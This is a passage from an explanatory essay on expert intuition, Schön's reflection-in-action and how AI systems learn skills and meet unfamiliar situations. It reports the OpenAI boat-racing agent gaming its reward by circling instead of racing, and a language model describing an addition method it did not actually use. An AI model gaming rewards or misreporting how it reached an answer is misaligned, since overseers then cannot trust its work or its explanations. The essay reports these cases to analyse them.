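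Many programs add a second part, called the actor, that chooses actions. The part that estimates values is called the critic. A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat the action it just took in that situation, and a negative error makes it less likely. The actor also has to vary its choices somewhat, or it would never find better ones.

Engineers call this procedure model-free because it includes no description of how the game works and no prediction of what an opponent will do. The program can respond quickly because it only has to retrieve or compute a learned response. The drawback is that when the world changes, the stored values are wrong until new experience corrects them, much like an American driver's habits in England.

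### Stuart Dreyfus changes his mind

Stuart Dreyfus was well placed to notice this work because he had written a book on optimisation with Richard Bellman, whose equation for the value of a situation lies behind temporal-difference learning. In *Neuroscience and operations research* (2010), he recalls that in 1986 he and his brother had conjectured "with trepidation" that the brain stores a large repertoire of past situations and finds one similar to the present. The conjecture was uncomfortably close to Simon's view, and they soon dropped it after learning that a network can respond to a whole situation without storing earlier ones separately.

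Stuart Dreyfus then went further in a 2004 article, "Totally Model-Free Learned Skillful Coping", and again in *System 0* (2014). In the later paper, he argues that expert intuition comes from something like actor-critic learning in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The title adds a third system to Kahneman's fast System 1 and slow System 2. On this view, System 1 works by association between memories and explains quick reactions to unfamiliar problems, while System 0 explains skill built up through long experience with feedback.

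He returns to the example of the outfielder. A simulated fielder could receive a reward of 1 for being close enough to the ball when it comes down and 0 otherwise, with no reward for the steps in between. After enough attempts, the fielder would run correctly without ever calculating where the ball will land. In people, he says, the brain's emotional system produces the reward signal, and the chemical dopamine carries it.

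There is good evidence that this kind of skill has its own place in the brain. People with amnesia learned to read mirror-reversed text although they could not remember the training sessions. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects the basal ganglia, lost skills but kept their memory for facts. In a study closer to chess, people spent 15 weeks learning a simplified form of shogi, or Japanese chess. As they learned, scans taken while they quickly chose moves in unfamiliar positions showed growing activity in the brain areas Dreyfus has in mind.

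It is much less certain that those areas run the algorithm. A scan shows where activity rises, which several learning rules could explain, and Dreyfus himself called the research "speculative" in 2010. He also dismisses memory too quickly. He fairly objects that Chase and Simon measured how well masters rebuild positions, not how they choose moves. But *Hubert Dreyfus on Perceptual Expertise* cites other experiments to argue that experts' recognition of objects depends on attention, memory and concepts, all of which the Dreyfus account leaves out.

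Dreyfus also admitted a large gap. Temporal-difference learning covers decisions "taken under a fixed perspective", but an expert's perspective shifts, as the outfielder's does when the ball carries too far. He thought the front of the brain selects what is relevant before the basal ganglia respond, but he knew of nobody who had explained in detail how the two work together. He also didn't expect System 0 to cope immediately when the world changes. It can detect that things are going worse than predicted, but the person then has to think or relearn.

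This is a surprising position for one of AI's best-known critics. If he is right, a person who acts intuitively in a familiar situation is using the results of a process that engineers had already written down, and a machine could have that kind of intuition in more than a figurative sense.

### Games played at a glance

Games were the first convincing test of whether machines acquire intuition. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a network that learned backgammon by temporal-difference learning from games against itself. It estimated the value of the position each legal move would produce and chose the best move. After 1.5 million practice games, version 2.1, which also looked ahead to the opponent's possible replies, lost to the expert Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Some of its opening moves contradicted accepted opinion, and leading players adopted them. A person playing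 twenty games a day would need about two centuries to get as much practice, so the program learned far less efficiently than people do.

Go was harder, because it has many more possible positions and good players often cannot say why a move looks right. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol that year. One part, the policy network, learned from 30 million positions in human games to predict the player's next move, and was right 57 percent of the time. After further training against versions of itself, it played without looking ahead and won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

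AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play without any human games. In 2017, DeepMind reported its strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without search, the network was rated 3,055. The first version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion 5–0, was rated 3,144 with search. Adding search to the new network raised its rating to 5,185. Human players also look ahead, and Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) quote the Dreyfus brothers' description of a chess master who "puts calculation in the service of intuition".

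The clearest case is a chess network described in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The network has 270 million parameters and was trained on positions from 10 million games, with scores calculated by the chess program Stockfish. It assigns a value to each legal move and plays the move with the highest value, without considering the opponent's possible replies. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, but its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2,299. Stockfish had searched extensively to produce the scores, so the network learned to judge moves immediately from another program's search, much as a student learns from a teacher's analysis.

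The Dreyfuses had run a human version of this experiment. Stuart asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to add up numbers read out at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. They concluded that he was playing by intuition, because the adding fully occupied his capacity for analysis. One player's games can't prove that, but if they were right about Kaplan, then judging by results alone, it is hard to see what a network that plays well without searching ahead lacks.

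They had allowed for this in 1992, when they saw "no obvious theoretical reason" why networks could not succeed at chess, where human needs and social behaviour matter little. But they wrongly thought a network would have to acquire a beginner's concepts, such as weakness on the king's side, before it could learn from experience, because they believed human experts come to agree with one another in this way. TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero began with random play.

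Language models offer a closer parallel to the human order of learning, in which explicit steps come first. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) further trained several models on school mathematics, common-sense questions and programming, rewarding only correct final answers. At first the models wrote longer reasoning without doing better. Then their accuracy rose, and their reasoning reached its greatest length before shrinking while accuracy held steady. At the end, the models performed just as well with written reasoning switched off. One of the three training methods, proximal policy optimisation, normally uses a critic much like the one in Stuart Dreyfus's account.

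The resemblance to a driver who stops needing the rules may be misleading. A model that writes less may still do as much internal work as before, and Singh and colleagues warn that shorter reasoning doesn't guarantee "internalization in a human-like sense". The written reasoning was also correct and complete less often as the answers improved. Once it began to shrink, the models rapidly got worse at the kinds of task they were not training on.

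### Asked how they did it

The Dreyfuses predicted that experts who have to explain their skill will offer a polished version of what they learned as beginners, and believe it. Stuart Dreyfus takes this as a reason not to build management software on interviews with experienced managers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how internal features of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another as it added 36 and 59. They found two main paths working in parallel. One estimated the size of the total, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

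The model's explanation closely matches the prediction, but the causes probably differ. A human expert once used the beginner's rules, whereas the model may never have added by carrying and could have learned to explain the method from people's written descriptions of it. Its explanation is a good account of how to add, and only its claim to have used that method is false. This matters for anyone who relies on a model's explanation to judge whether its answer is sound, and the same caution already applies to the explanations people give.

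The finding also counts against one of Stuart Dreyfus's conclusions. He holds that model-free skills cannot be explained even in principle, since they consist of connections shaped by every relevant experience. Lindsey and colleagues at least partly explained this one, in simple terms. The case of the neonatal nurses, whose warning signs became a training course, also suggests that other people can sometimes explain a skill its performer cannot describe.

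### Knowing what is relevant

The success of game-playing networks doesn't answer Hubert Dreyfus's objections that went beyond rules. The oldest concerns relevance. Suppose a robot with a long list of facts about a room detects that a window has opened. The temperature may change and the papers on the desk may move, but the room will stay the same size. The robot has to work out which facts to reconsider without checking them all. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Adding rules about what is relevant doesn't help, because the robot then needs further rules to decide which of those apply.

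In "Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian" (2007), Dreyfus argued that people never face this problem. Drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, he held that our skills and concerns have already organised the situations we find ourselves in. He criticised even Rodney Brooks's robots, which didn't use stored facts, because they responded only to a fixed set of features and could not learn that something new mattered.

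Networks avoid the regress because they do not work from a list. Training adjusts a network's response to the whole input, so no separate step is needed to pick out the relevant facts. When a language model processes a word, it gives some of the surrounding words more weight than others, using a weighting method learned in training. It can therefore use "river" to interpret "bank" without a rule linking the two words.

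The Dreyfuses anticipated this reply and argued in 1992 that the problem would return in another form. They told a story, which they call a legend, about a network that the army trained to spot tanks among trees. It did well until the researchers took new photographs. The original pictures with tanks had come from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The argument is sound whether or not this happened, because any set of examples fits more than one rule, and the examples alone don't determine which rule a network will learn.

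They concluded that a network would need the brain's size, architecture and initial connections, along with a human upbringing, before it generalised as people do. That now looks much too strong. Language models differ from brains in almost all these ways, yet they usually interpret an ordinary request as its writer meant it. Their training text presumably replaces much of an upbringing, since it records what a great many people thought worth mentioning. But a system can agree with people on common cases and still disagree with them on rare ones. The objection now depends on how often that happens, which only testing can show.

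### Having a body

White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, illustrates the argument from the body by comparing dribbling a basketball with miming it. The player adjusts to the friction of the ball on the skin, the bounce of the floor and even the temperature, and no mime can reproduce these adjustments without the ball. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Hubert Dreyfus held that we acquire skills by dealing with things, and that our skills then determine what responses things seem to us to call for. A chair looks like somewhere to sit to a creature that gets tired and can bend its knees. The 2007 paper concludes that a machine could share our sense of what is significant only if its makers gave it a model of a body very like ours, with the same needs, pleasures and ways of moving.

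The argument is strongest for skills in which the body supplies the information. Nobody has written down everything a nurse notices in a patient's colour and trembling, so a system that learns only from text will miss some of it. A camera or a pressure sensor may supply part of what is missing, and robots can be used to test how much. The argument does not apply to chess, as the Dreyfuses agreed. Most professional work falls between these two cases.

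In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how a language model's internal states could refer to anything outside the text. They argue that the states need the right causal and historical connection with the world, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model trained on what people wrote about chairs has such a connection, though an indirect one. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, what a system without a body knows can still be about chairs, even if it knows less about them than we do.

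### Caring how it turns out

The philosopher John Haugeland, who had studied with Hubert Dreyfus, wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". White's explanation is that people notice what bears on their goals, as the driver in a hurry does, and that their goals depend on who they are trying to be, such as a good parent. Learners also have to care. In the Dreyfus model, a competent driver who responds to a near miss only by revising a rule never becomes an expert.

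Stuart Dreyfus offers an effective reply in his later work. He writes that emotion is essential for acquiring a skill because it provides the reward signal. It "plays no role, however, in the real-time performance of a skill". If emotion contributes to learning by signaling how well things went, a number can do the same, as it did in TD-Gammon. On this view, a machine can acquire an intuition without caring about anything, although the process would not resemble anything we would call involvement.

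A reward can also measure the wrong thing. Dreyfus notes that System 0 can produce addiction when something hijacks the reward system, and machines have an equivalent problem. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. It scored more than human players usually did. A person who cared about racing would have seen that the points were not meant to reward circling.

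Better rewards can correct a case like that, but someone has to notice the mistake and decide what to reward instead. In the formula for temporal-difference learning, experience changes V, the estimate of how well things will go, while r, the reward, comes from outside. The eye doctor changed r by giving up on a cure and aiming instead to get the patient back to work. A language model can suggest a change like that, because the text it learns from covers people's aims as well as their methods, but a critic that had learned to value only cures would have scored the doctor's decision as a failure.

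## Reflection-in-action step by step

Schön describes how a professional changes an aim in the middle of a case, as the eye doctor did. The professional starts with routine action, is surprised, sees the problem in a new way, and tries something on the spot. The trial usually has some consequences that nobody planned, and the professional has to judge whether to keep the result.

### Routine and surprise

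Schön calls the routine part knowing-in-action. A tightrope walker's know-how lies in the way he crosses the wire, and he does not need to go through a plan first. *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* takes this point from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote that in acting intelligently "I am doing one thing and not two". Such knowledge is tacit, and people often cannot remember acquiring it.

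Knowing-in-action includes an ability to spot mistakes, but that ability can be narrow. Schön borrows an example from the architect Christopher Alexander. For generations, Slovakian peasants made beautiful shawls from yarn coloured with homemade dyes. They could see when a shawl had gone wrong and avoid repeating the fault. Then they got aniline dyes, and the shawls were never as good again. The makers knew how to correct a familiar pattern, but not how to create the designs that the new dyes required.

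When an action gives the expected result, people tend not to think about it. A surprise, pleasant or unpleasant, can make them think. A baseball pitcher who finds that his throws are working may study what he has been doing so that he can repeat it. Jazz musicians hear where the others are taking a piece and adjust their playing. Schön thought they probably did this through a "feel for the music" rather than in words.

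Practitioners may also fail to be surprised. Schön warned that specialists who repeatedly see the same kinds of case may "overlearn" what they know and stop noticing whatever doesn't fit. Or they may notice it but explain it away using what Schön called "junk categories". Technical analysts blame "politics" when their advice fails, and people in the helping professions dismiss a difficult client as a "problem tenant" or a "rebellious child".

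### Children balancing blocks

Schön showed the process in detail using an experiment by the psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who asked children to balance wooden blocks on a metal bar. Some blocks were plain, and others had extra weight at one end that was either easy or hard to see. Almost all the six- and seven-year-olds began by placing every block at its geometric centre. Slightly older children did the same, and when asked to add small blocks to one that was already balanced, they stacked as many as ten precariously over the middle instead of spreading them towards the ends. One child explained that "things always balance in the middle". The researchers called this a theory-in-action, a belief that shows in what someone does, whether or not they can state it.

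The theory failed on the weighted blocks. Some children applied it more carefully, putting the block at its centre again and making tiny corrections, then declared that it was impossible to balance. Others, mostly aged seven or eight, began to move the block away from its centre, first with the visibly weighted blocks and then, "almost reluctantly", with the others, often pausing partway through. Later, after a single failure at the centre, they quickly corrected towards the point of balance. In the end they lifted each block to feel where its weight lay and put it down close to the right place, without trying the centre.

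In Schön's terms, the failure was the surprise, and during the pauses the children questioned the idea that everything balances in the middle. Their new frame was that a block balances according to its weight, and they tested it with each placement. "Back-talk" is his metaphor for unplanned results that people have to take into account, such as a block that tips to the left. At first the children treated a fallen block simply as a failure, but later they used it to work out where the weight was.

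Surprise alone didn't make the children change their theory, because the children who gave up were surprised too. One of them said, "Heh, what's gone wrong with this one, it worked before". The children who changed their theory were generally older, so some of the difference may be ordinary mental development. The theories are the researchers' descriptions, since no one could observe the children's thoughts, and Schön accepts that the children probably did not represent the theories in words. The example also leaves out problem setting, since the adults had already decided that the task was to balance the blocks.

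### Petra's classrooms

People set a problem by choosing what to pay attention to, where to draw the boundaries, and what would count as an improvement. Schön's best-known case comes from a recording of a design class in the 1970s. "Petra", a first-year architecture student, was designing an elementary school, and "Quist" was her teacher.

Petra had drawn six separate classrooms and found them "too small in scale to do much with". She joined them in pairs to make three L shapes, which solved that problem. She noticed only after drawing them that the new layout also put first grade next to second, third next to fourth, and fifth next to sixth, which she had wanted for educational reasons. It also created a space that felt like a "home base".

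In *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*, Schön and Wiggins (1992) describe this as seeing, moving and seeing again. They say Petra didn't plan all the benefits from the start because she didn't yet know what else the change would affect, and because nobody can keep every consequence of a design in mind at once. By working only on scale at first, and taking up the other matters as she noticed them, she could deal with a complicated problem piece by piece.

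They also say that a move counts as a success when "you get what you intend, and you like what you get". Petra could be wrong even by her own standard, so this is not merely a matter of taste. She could have drawn the L shapes and found them no better than the six small rooms.

Her other, harder problem was that she had tried and failed to fit the building to the contours of a sloping site. In *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation* (Schön, 1983), Quist called the site "screwy" and said it gave her nothing to build a coherent plan on. He said she should instead impose a regular layout, "even if it is arbitrary", and that she could always break it up later.

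Quist put tracing paper over Petra's drawing and set the three L-shaped classrooms into the slope, one below another. The ground dropped by at most 15 feet across them, so each step could be about five feet. He realised that this was about the height of the tallest child, so the spaces between levels could become nooks. A much bigger or smaller drop would not have allowed this. A gallery that Petra had thought of as a passageway became the main feature of the plan. The finished arrangement "works slightly" with the contours, which Schön considered good enough.

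Schön calls the regular layout a frame experiment, because it tests a way of setting the problem. He calls each change Quist made within that layout a move experiment. Quist judged each change by its results, by whether it fit his earlier decisions, and by the new problems or possibilities it created. He rejected one position for the administration block because it "just ruins the whole idea".

The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The session lasted about twenty minutes, Quist judged his own drawing, and neither he nor Petra mentioned cost. Schön admits that Quist gives "no hint of detecting and correcting errors" in his own work, and suggests that Quist had tried many approaches to similar sites and, like a chess master, had a feeling for what would work. If so, Simon could say that Quist recognised a familiar type of problem and remembered a remedy, and the Dreyfuses could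 call it an expert's intuition. Petra was the one who was stuck, and she didn't find the new frame herself.

### Three kinds of experiment

Schön knew that few scientists would call this an experiment. In chapter 5 of *The Reflective Practitioner*, the 1983 book that contains both cases, he argued that people experiment for different purposes. In an exploratory experiment, they act only to see what happens. In a move-testing experiment, they act to bring about a particular change, as Petra did when she joined the classrooms. In a hypothesis-testing experiment, they act to decide between competing explanations.

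He argued that in practice one action often serves all three purposes. The eye doctor stopped treatment partly to see what would happen. Stopping was also a move to end the harm the drugs were doing, and it tested whether the glaucoma was a separate disease or a result of the treatment.

This kind of experiment follows looser rules than a laboratory experiment. Scientists try not to influence the result when they test a hypothesis, but practitioners want to improve the situation, so they try to make their hypothesis come true, as Quist did by adjusting his drawing until the regular layout worked. Schön thought this was legitimate as long as the attempt could fail and the practitioner would notice if it did. Practitioners may also stop when they are satisfied with the change, even if another explanation would fit just as well, whereas scientists should keep looking for evidence against rival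 explanations.

By Schön's standard, a new frame succeeds if it gives the person a problem they can solve and they like the result. It should also make the situation coherent, fit the person's basic values and theories, and keep the inquiry moving. Nearly all of this depends on the person's own judgement, so a doctor with a mistaken theory could fully meet the standard. It doesn't require an outside check, such as the training-school results that showed Kahneman's assessments of officer candidates were unreliable.

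### Is there time to reflect?

Michael Eraut, a British researcher on professional learning, raised a different objection in the mid-1990s. He argued that people who have to act fast have very little room to reflect, and that Schön's own examples do not show them doing it. A teacher with thirty restless pupils, for example, can't redo part of a lesson the way an architect can redraw a sketch on tracing paper.

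Schön's other cases support Eraut. In one, an investment banker spent a day with one of the largest banks in Latin America. Its figures looked fine, but he had a "gnawing feeling" that something was wrong. He worked out that his hosts had treated him with far more deference than his position warranted, and he refused to do any new business with them. Some months later the bank collapsed. The banker had a whole day to think. Schön also gives no examples of similar feelings that turned out to be mistaken.

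In another case, the people reflecting were watching others do the task. Teachers on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology watched a video of two boys separated by a screen. One boy had a pattern of coloured blocks and was telling the other how to copy it. The copy went wrong, and the teachers decided that the second boy was "unable to follow directions". Then a researcher pointed out that the first boy had asked for a green square, although all the squares were orange and only the triangles were green. When the teachers watched again, they saw that the second boy had used a green triangle and had then tried quite cleverly to make sense of the remaining instructions. This is a clear example of people changing their minds about what the problem was, but it happened after the event, and someone else gave them the clue.

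Schön could still count much of this as reflection "in" action, because his action-present can last for months. But then almost any thinking during a long project qualifies. Yanow and Tsoukas (2009), in *What is Reflection-In-Action?*, agree with Eraut that Schön's usage is not always distinct from reflection-on-action. They point to Schön's story about building a gate, in which he meets an unexpected problem, stops working and, still beside the gate, seems to sit back and think it over calmly.

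Roozenburg and Dorst, who study design, doubt that the process is as distinctive as Schön believed. They find his concept of framing fruitful, but they don't think his account as a whole offers a radical alternative to traditional models of problem solving. The evidence is also thin. According to *Donald Schon (Schön)*, an overview of his work, he studied a small number of practitioners closely, and many people took up his ideas quickly and enthusiastically. A few detailed cases can show what reflection-in-action looks like, but not how common it is or whether professionals who do it get better results than those who don't.

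### Kinds of surprise

Yanow and Tsoukas try to correct Schön's concept of reflection-in-action. They argue that he treated all surprises alike, and that small and large surprises call for different responses. They take their categories of surprise from Hubert Dreyfus's interpretation of Heidegger and illustrate them with lost glasses and a faulty gearbox.

| Surprise | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
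| Malfunction | Switch to another habitual action, with hardly a pause | The glasses are not on the coffee table, so their owner tries the kitchen table |
| Temporary breakdown, mild | Pay attention to the task while carrying on | They are not there either, so the owner starts searching deliberately |
| Temporary breakdown, persistent | Stop to consider and plan, while still involved in the task | A driver tries different ways of coping with a faulty gearbox on the road |
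| Total breakdown | Step back and analyse | The driver stops and examines the gearbox as a mechanic would |

Yanow and Tsoukas's real case is a psychology lecturer, "Dr T", whom a researcher recorded for seven hours and then interviewed. While explaining a theory, Dr T stopped, looked up at the ceiling, looked down, and closed his eyes for a few seconds. Then he said, "I don't usually do this, but", and gave an example that was not in his notes. Yanow and Tsoukas think he had sensed that the students were puzzled, and they classify his response as attention to the task during a mild breakdown.

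Dr T's pause is much closer to fast work than anything in Schön's cases, though the account of what he was thinking during those seconds is partly guesswork. He also changed fairly little, finding another example for a theory he still meant to teach.

Yanow and Tsoukas also complain that Schön treats reflection too much as private thinking. They point out that actors who improvise use moves they have rehearsed with others and rely on standards their group shares. This is a useful addition, but Schön had seen part of it. The jazz musicians he describes can improvise together because they all know the same musical structure and have a stock of phrases ready.

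The table shows which responses fit into fast work, which addresses Eraut's point, but the quickest responses involve the least rethinking. Someone who checks the kitchen table is using an alternative they already had, like the outfielder who gives up on a catch. Yanow and Tsoukas expect a new view of the problem to emerge mainly from detached analysis, and by that stage the person has stopped doing the original task.

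### Surgeons who slow down

Surgeons are a better test than lecturers because they often cannot leave the task. For *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (2010), Moulton, Regehr and colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons from several specialties for about an hour each. They also watched five surgeons who operate on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts during 29 operations, over 147 hours.

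They were looking for the moment when a surgeon moves from automatic to more effortful work. They call this "slowing down", though the term refers to attention rather than speed. It took four forms, ranging from stopping the operation altogether to "fine-tuning", in which the surgeon kept operating while concentrating on some minor event. They call it "drifting" when a surgeon stays on automatic even though the situation calls for more attention, and this led to errors and near misses.

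Drifting seems to be a particular danger in easy cases. One surgeon from the study, quoted by HealthLeaders Media, said that "bile duct injuries always happen in easy gall bladders". The team was chatting during a straightforward operation, and nothing seemed to need their full attention.

In *‘Slowing Down When You Should’* (2010), a companion paper, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues report that surgeons plan some of their slowing down before an operation begins. A surgeon may plan to slow down when tying the blood vessels above the thyroid gland, or because a patient's scan looked unusual. Surgeons also slow down in response to something unexpected, such as a tumour that has stuck to the tissue around it. They said that tiredness and confidence affected whether they slowed down. Planning improves on waiting for a surprise, as in Schön's account, because a surgeon who knows where operations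 tend to go wrong can pay attention before anything does.

These studies partly answer Eraut. Surgeons can evidently change how they work during demanding, skilled action. But a surgeon can concentrate harder without reconsidering what the operation is for, so a change in attention falls short of the reframing Schön described.

The studies also can't show how much slowing down protects patients. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgement, so there was no group with poor judgement to compare them with. Often the only sign of drifting is an error, so nobody knows how many times surgeons drifted without making one. In a later project, the Moulton Lab asked ten surgeons, who had each done more than 250 keyhole gall bladder removals, to think aloud while watching edited videos of that operation.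 This lets researchers compare different surgeons' reactions to the same events, but the surgeons aren't operating while they watch.

### When a good idea hides a better one

A familiar method can stop people from seeing another, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in the 1940s with puzzles about measuring water. After several puzzles that all needed the same long method, many people said the next one was insoluble, although a simple method would have solved it. People who saw only that last puzzle solved it quickly.

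Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, tested whether knowing many methods protects experts from this. They used chess problems that had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. In one problem, the familiar solution was a five-move "smothered mate", which traps a king behind its own pieces. The better solution was a checkmate in three moves.

The players had to find the fastest win. After an average of 37 seconds, they all said it was the smothered mate, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*. The researchers then showed them a similar position in which only the three-move solution worked, and the players found it easily. When they heard that this solution had also been available in the first position, they didn't believe it, and one of them said, "I would have noticed such a simple solution".

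Bilalić and colleagues found that when the familiar solution was present, experts did about as well as players three standard deviations below them in skill. A standard deviation in chess ratings is about 200 points, so the loss was about 600 points. In an ordinary match, a player rated 600 points above an opponent would expect to score about 97 percent. But the effect was weaker in stronger players, so expertise gave some protection as well as creating the problem.

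The researchers also tracked players' eye movements. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report that the first idea kept drawing players' attention to the parts of the board that supported it, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives. An expert who says "I considered other options" may therefore be sincere but wrong. This is a serious problem for Schön's standard of success, which relies on practitioners' own sense of how their inquiry went.

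Experts are much better at abandoning a familiar idea when it is bad than when it is good but not the best. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, used problems in which the familiar move was sometimes good but not the best, and sometimes a blunder. When it was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it. When it was good, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout, and only some experts gradually looked away and found the better move.

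Schön's process is therefore more likely to lead a professional to change a method that fails than one that works fairly well. When a weighted block falls off the bar, a child can see that something is wrong. The smothered mate still wins the game, so the player has no reason to be surprised. Quist's layout also worked and he liked it, which by Schön's standard was a good reason to stop looking.

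## How AI systems meet the unfamiliar

Quist and Petra decided what to do next by looking at what they had just drawn. In his 1992 paper, Schön listed what a program would have to reproduce to design as people do. It would need to judge quality, change its aims and notice unintended consequences. It would also need to follow Petra's cycle of seeing, moving and seeing again, and to pick out figures from marks on a page. Finally, it would need a stock of earlier designs to adapt to each new site, and a way to communicate with designers who saw the same situation differently.

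Schön called picking out figures "extremely, perhaps fundamentally, difficult to reproduce in a computer program", although it sounds easy. He and the architect William Porter gave several practising architects the same outline of a branch library, with six possible entrances, and asked for guidelines on using them. Within seconds one architect, "Harry", saw end entrances and middle entrances, and he based all his later reasoning on that division. "Benny" saw three pods around a middle, and worried about how to connect them. He then noticed that the outline could also be two Ls back to back, which gave him a new problem because there was no space to move between them. The problem each architect set depended on the figure they saw in the drawing.

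Schön called the things and relationships a designer works with a "design world". He did not see how programs could match designers' results unless the work stayed inside a world fixed in advance. He could imagine two uses for such a program. It could do a narrow part of a design job, where everyone might safely take the terms for granted. Or someone could compel designers to adapt to the program's world, in which case he wondered what would become of their own sense of quality. He thought a program that assisted designers was much more promising than one that replaced them.

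### Fixed worlds and open ones

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles, made a similar prediction in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation argued that reasoning models can automate work in a field under two conditions. The underlying language model must already know enough about the field, and there must be an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. Programming often meets both conditions, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. So does mathematics, where AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems.

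An exact check works much like Schön's fixed world, because someone has decided beforehand what counts as success. Most of what matters in architecture can't be checked this way. Engineers can calculate whether a roof will hold, but not whether a group of classrooms feels like a "home base".

A direct test of Schön's prediction would be to give an AI design tool and several architects the same open brief, then have other architects judge the results without knowing who produced them. Testing AI on scientific research is a rough substitute, since researchers also have to decide what is worth pursuing. R&D World, a trade news site, describes a trial in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They competently reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers'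 comments, and the reviewers rejected their papers.

These agents had trouble with what Schön called appreciation, the ability to see that something is bad and needs fixing. The trial report came out around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the agents presumably ran on earlier models. The trial supports Schön's prediction for those agents, but one trial in one field cannot establish it for design.

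His list also combines abilities that have developed at different speeds. Anyone in an unfamiliar situation has to notice that it is unfamiliar, explore it, and remember what they learn. Researchers have tested AI systems on each of these abilities.

### Noticing

Noticing the unfamiliar depends partly on metacognition. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, separates monitoring one's thoughts from controlling them. A doctor is monitoring when she senses that a diagnosis doesn't fit, and exercising control when she then deliberately goes back over the alternatives. Conway-Smith writes that researchers widely regard metacognition as a major capability missing from current AI, and argues that engineers will have to build it in.

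Griot and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, using a set of medical questions called MetaMedQA. Some of the questions lack the correct option, and others are impossible to answer. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) used MetaMedQA to test two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1 nano and the much stronger GPT-5.5. For each of 1,373 questions, each model gave an answer, a numerical confidence, and a judgement on whether it needed more information.

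| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| Telling right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

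A well-calibrated model is right 80 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 80 percent. To measure expected calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences. For the Brier score, they count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, square the difference between that value and the stated confidence, and average the results. An answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Stating 50 percent every time, which gives no information about which answers are right, would score 0.25, better than GPT-4.1 nano did.

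GPT-5.5's Brier score is much lower, mostly because it answered more questions correctly. A model with the same accuracy that stated 84.9 percent confidence every time would score about 0.128, only slightly worse than GPT-5.5's 0.112. The fifth row is a better guide to self-knowledge. It gives the chance that a model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance was about 82 percent for GPT-5.5 and 58 percent for GPT-4.1 nano, which is not much better than a coin toss.

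The last two rows come closest to Schön's idea of surprise. The eye doctor had to notice that none of the usual treatments suited the patient. GPT-5.5 overlooked almost a third of the missing answers and more than four in ten of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence was still high when it was wrong. It could judge fairly well which answers were likely to be wrong but was worse at recognizing when the question itself was flawed, which makes it hard to treat metacognition as something a system either has or lacks.

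The gap that Griot and colleagues found had therefore narrowed but not closed by the spring of 2026. The comparison probably exaggerates the rate of progress, because one model is small and the other is large. It also includes no doctors, who might also pick the least bad option in an exam. OpenAI has released several stronger models since then, and these figures do not show how well they recognise a faulty question.

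### Changing a judgement by the right amount

Someone who notices a new fact also has to decide how much it matters. Medical schools test this with script concordance questions. The test-taker reads a short case and a hypothesis, for example that a heart attack is causing a patient's chest pain. The test-taker is then given a new fact, perhaps that pressing on the chest brings on the pain, and rates how much more or less likely it makes the hypothesis. According to *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance*, the score depends on agreement with a panel of experts, whose answers may differ.

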